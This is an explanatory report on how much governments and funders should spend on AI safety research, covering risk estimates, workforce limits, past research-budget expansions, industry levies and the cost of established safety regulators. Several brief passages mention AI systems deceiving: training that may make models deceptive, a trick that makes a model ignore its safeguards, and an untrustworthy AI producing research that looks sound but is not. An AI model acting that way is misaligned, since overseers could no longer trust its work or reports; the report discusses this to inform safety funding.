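In Gan's model, a regulator can take 11.5 percent of customers' services during the period, equivalent to about two months' service. If the company devotes a constant share of its computing to safety research, it can raise that share to 14.8 percent, lowering the probability of disaster from 75 percent to 58 percent. If it concentrates safety work at the start, when more than a third of its computing goes to safety, the probability falls to 51 percent. If the initial probability is 25 percent, concentrating safety work at the start lowers it to 14 percent.

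Taking the computing from capability research instead would give safety researchers more time but delay better models. Which source costs less depends largely on how much computing customers could use once the research is finished, and also on how much the company already spends on research. Anthropic's accounts show that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. Because so much of the computing already goes to other uses, Gan's rule favours slowing capability research.

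These results don't show how much a government should spend, and they too depend on an assumption about how effective safety work is. Gan took the risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of disaster from 75 to 40 percent. The case for spending early also assumes that lessons from today's models will still hold for much more capable ones. If they do, a government that waits for clear signs of danger will get less safety for its money.

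### Disputed probabilities

Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of several thousand. The table applies some of them to the example country and shows how much removing one-hundredth of the risk would be worth. Growiec and Prettner collected all of these estimates except the survey result.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Value of removing one-hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below $3.3 billion |
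| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $125 billion |
| AI researchers (survey median, lower figure) | 5% | $1.65 trillion |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | 50% | $16.5 trillion |

The estimates cover different periods and slightly different outcomes, and the highest value is more than people could pay. Still, resolving the dispute would determine whether a country should spend a few billion dollars or a few percent of GDP, though it matters much less for an office with $10 million.

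A government that can't tell who is right should average the estimates, weighted by its confidence in each, rather than choose the most convincing one. Suppose it is 90 percent confident in LeCun's 0.01 percent and 10 percent confident in the survey's 5 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, 50 times LeCun's figure. The highest estimates strongly influence this average, so it matters whether they deserve any weight. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

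*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models such as Jones's assume a powerful AI with the wrong goals would harm people. It instead examines what reasons such a system would have to help or harm them.

### Unknown effectiveness

People who agree on the danger could still disagree about the budget by a factor of 20 or more, because they could disagree about how far spending would reduce it. Shulman and Thornley's assumptions imply that each $1 billion cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 2.5 in a million. In Jones's baseline case, the first $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.11 in a million. The two figures describe different dangers and different measures, and neither comes from an experiment or a historical record.

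The effect could even be negative, because alignment research that makes a model easier to sell may also bring in money for building more dangerous ones.

Uncertainty is no reason to spend almost nothing, as Lee told critics of the Statement on AI Inconsistency. If a $1 billion programme has a one-in-ten chance of cutting the risk by 10 in a million, and otherwise does not reduce it, its expected benefit in the example country is $3.3 billion. The programme may also show which methods work. This supports spending billions, to the extent that the field can use the money, and raising the budget as the evidence grows, but not raising it to 1 percent of GDP immediately.

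### Discounting

Discounting makes future benefits count for less than present ones. According to Shulman and Thornley, the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use rates of 3 and 7 percent, while the Environmental Protection Agency uses 2 and 3 percent.

The dispute over the discount rate matters little for people who expect dangerous AI within a decade, but it could decide how much spending is justified for those who expect it late in the century. The $1.27 trillion benefit, if received in ten years, is worth $646 billion today at 7 percent and about $1.04 trillion at 2 percent. If received in 50 years, it is worth about $43 billion at 7 percent and $472 billion at 2 percent.

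### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet more than a new species. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would spread through the economy over decades, giving companies, courts and regulators time to deal with its harms as they appeared. On this view, the risk of extinction is very small, and most of the spending that Jones's model supports would be wasted.

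A modest public budget would still be easy to justify. If a life is valued at $10 million, CAISI would pay for itself by preventing one death a year, or $10 million of fraud or damage to computer systems. More of the money would go to safety in a broad sense, such as tracking incidents and protecting hospitals and power grids. Companies already have reasons to prevent ordinary harms, because they could otherwise lose customers and be sued, so some public spending might only replace private spending.

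A government would have to be extremely confident that AI is a normal technology to ignore the larger risks. If it were 99 percent sure, and put the risk of disaster at 5 percent if it was wrong, the overall probability of disaster would be 0.05 percent. Removing one-hundredth of that risk would be worth about $16.5 billion in the example country.

### How governments justify climate and defence spending

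The social cost of carbon provides a direct test of whether additional climate spending is worthwhile. It is an estimate of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, which the Environmental Protection Agency put at about $190 in 2023. A subsidy is worthwhile if it prevents a tonne of emissions for less than that.

Suppose a tax credit costs $50 for each tonne of emissions that subsidised wind and solar farms avoid. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate implies that only about a third of the investment depends on the credits, so each tonne avoided because of the credit would cost about $150, which is much closer to the limit.

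The social cost of carbon is disputed, and it depends heavily on the discount rate and on whether harm to foreigners counts. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included that harm, which can change decisions about power plants and vehicles. In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using the measure except where the law requires it. Britain instead values carbon by the cost of meeting its legal targets. This method helps officials find the cheapest way to reach a target, but it doesn't show whether the target is worth reaching.

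Governments often don't base large climate budgets on cost-benefit analysis. The EU's 30 percent climate target was a political choice, and most of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits had no cap. Economists can still check individual climate programmes afterwards because engineers can measure emissions, but AI safety has no equivalent unit of harm.

Governments rarely apply a cost-benefit test to defence budgets. Planners start with threats and a strategy, then compare ways of meeting a military requirement. Their studies can show which of two missiles does a job more cheaply, but not whether the job is worth its cost. In 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and related security by 2035, a target they set by negotiation.

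Nobody can show how many wars the last billion dollars of military spending prevented, or how many AI disasters a research grant prevented. But defence planners have centuries of wars to study, while AI safety researchers have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

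## Could a much larger public budget be spent well?

Governments could probably raise their spending on AI safety, narrowly defined, from about $120 million a year to $300–500 million within three years without wasting much of it. A tenfold increase, to $1.2 billion, would be hard to spend well that soon unless most of it paid for computing.

Whether a much larger budget could be spent well depends on the field's absorptive capacity, meaning how much money it can spend in a year before further money achieves little. AI safety needs trained researchers, people to manage them, computing power, access to the most advanced models, and research questions that experts agree are worth answering. If one of these is missing, more of the others may not help. For example, a laboratory with plenty of chips will produce little if it has nobody to design the experiments.

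A government can rent computing within days, but a grant can't give a university team the right to study a model that a company hasn't released. UK AISI does have such access, and its job notice, *Expression of Interest*, offers recruits work on several advanced models before their release. The notice also invites ideas for controlling future AI agents that don't fit any of the institute's current lines of work, which suggests that the research agenda is still unsettled.

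People to manage the grants are scarce too. In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving had about 70 people working on AI safety grants and expected to commit $1 billion that year, or about $14 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation had two people to manage an expected $250 million.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, has the best available count of people working on AI safety. It estimates that there were about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The post's author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff from its website.

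The AI safety workforce has probably grown less since 2022 than it seems. Non-technical staff appear to have increased fivefold in three years, or about 70 percent a year. But a trend fitted to the organisations' founding dates gives only about 30 percent a year, according to another version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Much of the difference may come from a more thorough search. For technical staff, the trend is 21 percent a year.

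The count also misses people. Commenters pointed out that many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the name, and that the list barely covers Chinese institutes. It gives AISI 50 technical staff, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute has recruited more than 100. In other places the count is too high. It lists 25 staff at a Cambridge research centre, though an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, and it includes one research group twice in the technical list.

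No newer count of the whole field seems to exist. If both trends continued, it had about 1,400 people by September 2026.

### What a tenfold increase would require

Governments and philanthropists provided about $620 million to $690 million for AI safety in 2025, or roughly $600,000 for each person in the field. For 2026, they provided $1.1 million to $1.4 million per person. Neither figure is a true cost per researcher, because some of the money is for later years and companies pay about a tenth of the people counted. But funding is clearly growing faster than the workforce.

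Raising public spending tenfold would add about $1.08 billion a year. The number of people it would have to employ depends on how much computing and other support each of them uses:

| Yearly cost per person | Extra people needed |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | 3,600 |
| $600,000 | 1,800 |
| $1.2 million | 900 |

Even the middle row lists more people than the whole field has now. If the field grows by 25 percent a year, roughly the current trend, it will add about 1,300 people in three years. If a quarter of them took publicly funded jobs at $600,000 each, public spending could rise by about $200 million, or by about $400 million if half did. Half would be a lot, since donors are trying to hire the same people. If the field has twice as many people as were counted, governments could spend more.

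A tenfold increase in all public and philanthropic funding for AI safety, to at least $15 billion a year, would pay for about 25,000 people at the same cost per person. At its current growth rate, the field would take 13 years to reach that size.

### What happened when Congress doubled health research

Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, compare the years before the increase with its final year:

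| | 1995–1998 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (1995 prices) | $12 billion | $22 billion | +83% |
| Average grant (1995 prices) | $255,000 | $313,000 | +23% |
| Grant applications | 24,355 | 34,710 | +43% |
| Grants awarded | 7,080 | 10,393 | +47% |
| Success rate | 29% | 30% | Almost none |

Applications rose almost as fast as awards, so a scientist's chance of winning a grant hardly changed. Universities also admitted 23 percent more biomedical doctoral students, who would need jobs or grants of their own a few years later.

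Hur and colleagues then looked at postdocs, who are researchers in temporary posts after their doctorate. They used 3,669 responses from biomedical postdocs to government surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003, and adjusted for factors such as age, family and type of university. After the increase, postdocs stayed longer in temporary jobs, but their publications and conference papers didn't change significantly. The results differed by citizenship. Americans stayed longer and published no more, while foreigners with permanent residence published more without staying longer.

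This is weaker evidence of waste than it may seem. The surveys covered papers from the previous five years, so even the 2003 answers included work from the start of the doubling. Total output can also rise while output per postdoc stays flat, because there are more postdocs.

The evidence on careers is more discouraging. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that the number of postdocs, many of them trained abroad, grew faster than the number of permanent faculty posts. Even among winners of a prestigious NIH fellowship who started between 1992 and 1994, only 27 percent had a tenured or tenure-track job eight years later.

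Then the budget stopped growing. Grant success rates fell to historic lows between 2003 and 2013, according to *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, partly because the larger workforce needed more money than NIH had. The 2008 recession and the federal budget cuts of 2013 made the decline worse. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the doubling did not seem to produce a large increase in high-quality research, and that it worsened some existing problems for younger scientists.

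Multi-year grants make a sudden stop in budget growth especially hard on new applicants. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes four-year grants, so a quarter of its money becomes free each year. If its budget jumps to $200 million, it still owes $75 million on old grants and can start new ones worth $125 million a year. If the budget then stays flat, the next year it owes $175 million and has only $25 million for new grants. An applicant who finishes training in that second year faces far worse odds than one who finished a year earlier, although the budget is twice its old size.

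The NIH budget grew by about 15 percent a year, whereas a tenfold rise in AI safety spending over three years would mean growth of 115 percent a year. AI safety is starting from a much smaller base, and a thousand extra researchers is few compared with the number of existing computer scientists. But a government that wants to expand the field should also commit to funding it in later years, and pay for permanent jobs as well as fellowships.

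### Higher pay instead of more research

Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly offers more money, some of it raises the pay of existing researchers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data on wages and found that federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay significantly, above all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of how well research funding works may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. A programme that seems to have bought $150 million of additional research may have bought only $100 million to $115 million.

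Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) gives the period as 1968 to 1994 and adds that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, didn't get the same pay rises. That makes it less likely that pay was rising in every field of engineering. The article also says that most of the money went into higher salaries, which is a stronger claim than Goolsbee's own "a significant fraction".

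Higher pay can attract people into a field and keep them there. AI safety has a larger pool of potential recruits than aeronautics did, because someone who already trains AI models can move to safety work without another degree. The effect will probably be strongest for the few hundred people with experience of the most advanced models, whom governments, donors and AI companies all want to hire.

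### Applications for public grants

The Alignment Project, the grant programme that AISI leads, is the best recent test of demand for funding. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Assessors shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. With £27 million available, the average grant was about £450,000.

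Fewer than 8 percent of applicants got money, compared with about 30 percent at NIH, but that doesn't mean the programme could have usefully spent ten times as much. Funding all the other applications at the same average grant would have cost about £330 million, but the assessors had rejected seven out of eight applications before the final stage. Funding the other 41 on the shortlist would have cost about £18 million. The cost of funding all the good work that was turned down is probably between these figures and much closer to the lower one, although a panel with a bigger budget might have drawn up a longer shortlist.

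The list of winners suggests that grants can bring in people from outside the field. It includes economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and a Stanford team developing a more predictable way to train models. A headcount of AI safety organisations would have left out most of these researchers.

When UK AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It now says on the programme's website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who spent the spring preparing a proposal, or turned down another job to do so, won't get that time back if the budget later grows.

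### Hiring at the institutes

AISI has shown that a government can hire AI specialists if it changes its usual rules. British civil service jobs normally require open competition, which is slow, but top AI candidates expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let AISI fill certain kinds of post without open competition, as long as candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. It first allowed a small number of these hires, then raised the limit after checking how AISI used the exception.

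AISI needed a similar workaround for pay. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top level, the ordinary salary is £74,605 and a technical allowance adds £70,395. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the ordinary salary, excluding the allowance, into a pension. The top offer is worth about $194,000 before the pension, far below what the leading AI companies can pay.

Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that slow security clearance can keep experts without a long history in Britain out of classified discussions. Name-blind recruitment, which is meant to be fair, can also make specialist talent harder to spot. A bigger budget won't fix these problems, though fixing them wouldn't cost much.

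CAISI has more basic problems. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that in November the office still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The article also described concern about the office's independence because staff were reporting to the White House. Congress could give the office the $28 million in the budget request, but without a permanent leader or published results, it would have trouble spending the money well, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

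### Computing as a way to spend more

Computing is the easiest way to spend a large sum quickly. Giving each of the field's roughly 750 technical researchers $500,000 of computing a year would cost $375 million a year, three times what governments now spend on AI safety in the narrow sense. Reaching $1.2 billion in three years would take $700 million to $900 million of computing a year, on top of the extra staff. That is large for a public research programme but about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025.

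Some safety research clearly needs a large budget. Testing whether a training method makes models deceptive may mean training many models, some of them large, because a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The Alignment Project already offers its grantees cloud computing and credits for using commercial models.

General AI programmes help safety research less. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new centre that will widen researchers' access to computing to help them develop AI. Unless the government reserves a share for safety, most of the computing will go to other work.

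A computing budget is easy to waste, because teams can spend all of it without running useful experiments. Some of the money would go to the cloud businesses of companies that build advanced AI. The government could limit waste by starting with small allocations and giving more to teams whose early experiments work.

### AI systems that do research

AI agents can already write experimental code and analyse results. If they could do most safety research, a government could get more research done by paying for computing power, and the shortage of trained people would matter less.

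The number of researchers needed to spend a larger budget well depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI does 80 percent of the work on a typical project, each researcher can handle at most five times as many projects, because the remaining 20 percent still takes human time. Ten times as many projects would then need at least twice as many researchers. If AI does only half the work, they would need at least five times as many.

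The remaining work may well be the hardest. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a tester can see whether a trick makes a model ignore its safeguards. It is far harder to judge whether a training method will keep a much more capable system honest, and an untrustworthy AI system could produce research that looks sound but isn't. Hiring people who can check results would therefore still be worthwhile.

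AI agents that can do safety research will also speed up capability research, and AI companies will have the best agents first. Governments could prepare by agreeing in advance to buy computing power for automated safety research once the agents pass certain tests. Reserving the money this way would avoid both spending it too early and waiting another budget year for it.

### Would public money replace private money?

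Public spending can displace private spending in two ways. A company may stop paying for work that a government now does. Or the government may bid up researchers' pay, so companies can afford fewer researchers. Goolsbee concluded that federal funding crowds out private research by raising researchers' pay, even at firms that get no federal money.

Other economists have found that private research rises when public funding does. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied the large increases in defence research in rich countries after 2001. They found that 10 percent more public money led to 4.3 percent more private research, according to ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank. On that estimate, each public dollar in the United States led to about one more private dollar. In a later version of the study, which covers 23 years, the estimate is 52 cents (ITIF (2021)),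 which is still an increase in private research rather than crowding out.

Both findings can be true. Pay can rise while companies do more research, for example because they hope to win defence contracts or to sell products based on what they learned. Those incentives are weaker in AI safety, since governments buy few safety products. So the defence result shows that public money doesn't always displace private money, but not that public spending on AI safety would attract it.

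The risk that public money will displace private money depends on the work. If a government pays to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably, it is probably paying for something companies would do anyway. Paying for independent tests of companies' models carries less of this risk, because companies can't independently test their own models. Donors may also withdraw when governments start funding the same work, but they could move their money to work that governments can't easily fund, such as criticism of government policy.

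Displacing some private research might even be useful. If AISI hires an engineer who would otherwise have made models more capable, capability research slows slightly. But a few hundred such hires would have only a tiny effect on the AI industry.

### Faster capabilities and weak research

Critics also worry that public money for safety would speed up AI, because alignment research often improves AI products. A government that wants its own AI industry to win may even prefer safety work that does this. Funders can reduce this risk by favouring projects with little commercial value, such as ways to detect dangerous abilities, investigate incidents or verify that a company has kept a promise. Some risk would remain, because developers can use even a good test to find their models' weaknesses.

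The worry about weak research is better supported. Once the best 60 proposals have been funded, more money goes to the next 60, which are probably weaker. NIH's experience also shows that a fast-growing budget can fill temporary jobs without clearly raising output per researcher. But public research has a good record over longer periods. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) covers every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US agencies. It found that increases outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity, with an implied return of 140 to 210 percent. Those gains came from research that helped companies produce more. Productivity figures don't capture the value of preventing a disaster, so the study supports public research in general more than it supports AI safety.

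Even a very small cut in the risk of catastrophe would justify a budget of $1 billion a year, so some waste would be acceptable. That is a reason to tolerate failed projects, but not to fund people who have no plausible idea.

### Should AI companies pay?

Companies profit from advanced AI while other people bear much of the risk, so many would think it fair for the companies to pay to reduce it. They already contribute voluntarily. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and HM Treasury expects up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for its biosecurity laboratory. But a company can stop a voluntary contribution when the research becomes inconvenient, and credits give the laboratory a reason to build its work around the donors' products.

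A compulsory levy would provide steadier funding. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026. A levy of 0.1 percent on that spending would raise $650 million, more than five times what governments worldwide spend on AI safety in the narrow sense, and 0.2 percent would pay for a tenfold increase. Capital spending is a crude basis for a levy, because it includes data centres for ordinary business software and misses developers that rent their computers. A levy on the computing used to train large models would fall more directly on the source of the risk, but the government would have to measure that computing.

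Most of the money would come from American companies, so Congress could introduce such a levy far more easily than Parliament could. Britain could charge a fee for each model that AISI tests, as regulators in some other industries do. A fee would cover testing, but it would be a poor way to fund basic research that benefits every developer. The fee could also deter companies from submitting models if testing remained voluntary.

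Funding the institute through either a levy or fees risks making it dependent on the AI industry. If AI investment fell by half, so would the revenue from a levy on it, perhaps just as the institute had hired more staff. An institute funded by fees may also hesitate to offend the companies that pay them. The government could reduce both problems by collecting the money itself and giving the institute a fixed budget for several years. Voters also benefit from safer AI, which is an argument for some tax funding.

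A levy wouldn't raise the field's absorptive capacity, however. A dollar from OpenAI can hire no more researchers than a dollar from taxpayers.

### Rules instead of research money

Governments can also require companies to do safety work. Companies already have the models, the computers and many of the experts, so a requirement avoids some of the shortages that limit public research. If a law had required developers to use 10 percent of their research computing for safety in 2025, Anthropic alone would have had to provide about $410 million worth of computing, based on its spending that year. That is more than three times what governments worldwide spend on AI safety in the narrow sense.

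The first difficulty would be defining safety work, since companies would have a strong incentive to relabel product improvements as safety work. A rule about results, such as a requirement to show that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, is harder to satisfy by relabelling, but it only works where a reliable test exists. A law also can't make companies use safety methods that haven't been invented, and companies have little reason to pay for research that their competitors could use for free.

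Rules would also increase competition for the same scarce people. If every developer had to double its safety staff within a year, salaries would rise and public institutes might lose some of their best testers. A transition period of two or three years would give new researchers time to train.

For these reasons, rules can replace public spending on routine testing but not on basic research or on checking what companies report, which takes skilled staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts CAISI's staff at about ten people. That is too few to examine detailed safety evidence from every major developer, so a US law that relied on company testing would need a larger public institute to enforce it.

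## What level of funding would mark a mature field?

A mature AI safety programme in the United States would probably cost taxpayers and companies about $1 billion a year, roughly what the country spends on regulating nuclear power. This figure is a judgement based on what older safety agencies cost. A mature field also needs legal powers, trained staff, agreed standards and published statistics, most of which AI safety still lacked in late 2026.

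### What established safety agencies cost

The table covers the US agencies for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and cyber defence. Budgets are for fiscal 2026 unless the table gives another year. The revenue shares are rough because they assume annual sales of $31–39 billion for nuclear power, $250 billion for airlines and $500 billion for prescription drugs.

| Agency | Yearly budget | Paid by industry fees | Staff | Budget as a share of industry revenue |
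|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $972 million | 84% | About 2,800 | 2.5–3% |
| Safety arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | About $1.75 billion (2024) | Almost none | More than 7,000 | 0.7% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), human drugs only | $2.5 billion | 73% | About 6,900 | 0.5% |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | About $2.9 billion | None | About 3,300 | No single industry |

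For every $100 billion that AI developers earn in a year, these shares would give a regulator between $500 million and $3 billion. Nuclear power is at the top of the range because the industry is small and a single accident can be very costly. People who think advanced AI is at least as dangerous as nuclear power would choose a share near the top.

The NRC licenses and inspects reactors and other users of radioactive material. It must collect $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget in fees, according to NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Companies pay $188.2 million of that for specific services, such as reviewing a reactor design, at $337 per staff hour. Annual charges bring in the other $630.6 million. The annual charge for an operating power reactor is about $5.6 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. A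 large reactor sells roughly $350 million of electricity a year, so the charge is about 1.6 percent of its revenue.

Taxpayers cover work that would be hard or unfair to charge for. They pay $13.7 million to exempt nonprofit educational institutions from fees, $10.4 million to reduce fees for small businesses and $19.2 million to prepare to regulate new types of reactor. An AI regulator would need similar exemptions if it wanted academic researchers and small companies to keep working on advanced models.

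Fees don't protect the NRC from cuts. The White House requested $892.3 million and 2,606 staff for fiscal 2027, which is 8.1 percent less money and 196 fewer staff than in 2026, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The agency's hourly rate has risen 5.9 percent, mainly because many staff resigned and it must spread its overheads over fewer working hours.

Companies have paid fees for drug reviews since a 1992 law introduced the system. Fees now provide $3.64 billion of the FDA's $7.07 billion budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). In the human drugs programme, they pay for 4,927 of the 6,929 staff, according to the FDA's *Operating Plan for FY 2026*. The 1992 law includes conditions meant to stop fees from replacing public money, but the agency's fee income has grown by 32 percent since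 fiscal 2021, while its funding from Congress has grown by only 4 percent.

The planned staff numbers may be too high. The health department said in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, and by December 2025 it had not published how many it had cut, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

The FAA's total budget is much larger than the cost of regulating aviation safety. The FAA requested $22.4 billion for fiscal 2027, but much of that pays for air traffic controllers and their equipment. Its safety arm, which certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots, costs less than a tenth as much. The engineers and inspectors in that arm who approve new aircraft designs have a budget of $379.2 million for 2026. AIA, the aerospace industry's trade association, asked Congress to provide at least as much for 2027. Manufacturers can't sell a new airliner until the FAA approves it, so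 they have a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. AI companies would have the same reason if the law required approval before they released a model.

The FAA keeps its costs down by letting manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators criticised the agency for relying too heavily on Boeing. An AI regulator that let developers test their own models would also be cheap, but it would risk relying too heavily on those developers.

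CISA resembles today's AI safety institutes more than the other three agencies do. It can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly offers companies advice, warnings and technical help. The White House requested $2.49 billion for fiscal 2027, over $385 million less than in 2026, according to AFCEA, an association for military and security technology. The agency would lose 867 of its 3,732 positions. The size of the cut is unclear because the White House compared its request with a stopgap funding level. CyberScoop also cites a budget appendix that gives the agency just over $2 billion in discretionary funding. CISA's experience suggests that an agency can have a large budget and still be easy to cut, especially if companies don't need its approval for anything.

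### The climate panel's small budget

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had great influence on a budget of around 1 percent of the NRC's. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming helped make net zero emissions by about 2050 a common goal for governments and companies.

The IPCC costs little to run because others pay for most of the work. More than 600 scientists are writing its next assessment, and their universities and institutes pay their salaries. If 650 authors each give a quarter of their time, and a full-time scientist costs $200,000 a year, their employers contribute about $33 million a year. The assessment also draws on climate research that costs billions of dollars a year. The panel is influential partly because governments approve its summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to dismiss later.

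AI safety has begun to copy this model. The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, brought together about 100 experts under the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. Such bodies could cost as little as the IPCC, but they have much less independent research to assess. Climate scientists can use public satellite data, while the companies that build advanced AI models hold many of the facts about them.

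### A secure budget and more than one funder

Congress sets the budgets of the NRC, the FAA and the FDA every year, but all three agencies have a permanent basis in law. CAISI still has no such basis, and Britain's science ministry can change AISI's planned budget. The European Union's AI Office is more secure, because the AI Act gives the European Commission continuing duties.

AI safety also depends on very few funders. Britain provides about four-fifths of public spending in the narrow sense, and Coefficient Giving provides more than half of philanthropic funding. Canada and Germany have recently made public funding less concentrated. They are giving C$300 million to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026).

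That is about US$215 million. If LawZero received it over five years, it would add about $43 million a year, raising public spending in the narrow sense by about a third. Canada and Germany together would be the second-largest public funder after Britain. A strict count might leave out part of the sum, because LawZero is developing advanced AI as well as studying its risks.

### Legal powers

The NRC, the FAA and the FDA can refuse to let a company operate a reactor, fly an airliner or sell a drug. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over AI models and depend largely on developers' cooperation. The European Commission has more authority under the AI Act, which lets it demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. China makes companies register public chatbots and assess their security before launch, although much of that process concerns political content.

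Much of US law on advanced AI comes from the states. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that laws or bills in California, New York and Illinois share enough core requirements for Congress to build a national law on them. OpenAI has an interest in this, since a single federal law could spare it from following different rules in each state. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company published the blueprint on June 2, 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI.

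In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release, and carry liability insurance. Licensing would shift the cost of producing safety evidence to developers, as drug companies pay for clinical trials, and the public budget would mainly pay people to check that evidence.

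### Training, standards and statistics

Nuclear engineers can take specialised degrees, and pilots and aircraft mechanics need licences. The FAA also publishes a yearly staffing plan for its safety arm. The *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* forecasts staffing needs and covers recruitment, retention and training. People usually enter AI safety through a computer science degree followed by a short course or a research fellowship of a few months, often paid for by a donor. There is no widely recognised qualification for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Informal training has helped the field grow quickly, but makes it harder for a new regulator to hire hundreds of competent inspectors.

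Aviation also has precise safety limits. The FAA requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes. AI has voluntary standards, such as NIST's risk framework, but no agreed limit on the chance of a catastrophe and no test that could show whether a company had met such a limit. Part of the difficulty is that a test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

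The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could limit each developer to an average of about a 1 percent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. It calls this limit "enormously high" but thinks it might still be very hard to meet. Spread evenly over a month, that risk is about 14,000 times the FAA's hourly limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, and the outcome would be far worse.

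Governments also publish detailed statistics on established industries, such as the average hours NRC staff work and the number of fatal airline accidents per million flights. Bengio told the Security Council that AI still needed a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Without these, nobody can tell whether AI incidents are becoming more frequent or companies are reporting more of them.

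Figures on research are also scarce. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. There is no similar figure for how much money independent researchers in China receive. Anthropic has published its safety share for a single week, but no regular series covers several companies.

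### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known target comes from Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers, who asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They first posted their paper in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power alone won't solve the main safety problems, which need their own research. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and say that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early. They also expect regulators to need far more money and talent than almost any current plan provides. These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't explain why the right share is a third rather than a fifth or a half. The paper describes a third as comparable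 to spending on AI capabilities, which could be true only if roughly another third goes to neither safety nor capabilities.

The target is close to the broad definition of AI safety spending, because it includes bias, AI-enabled crime and defences against misuse. The US government spends roughly $3 billion a year on AI research, so a third would be about $1 billion. A third of Anthropic's 2025 spending on research computing would have been about $1.4 billion.

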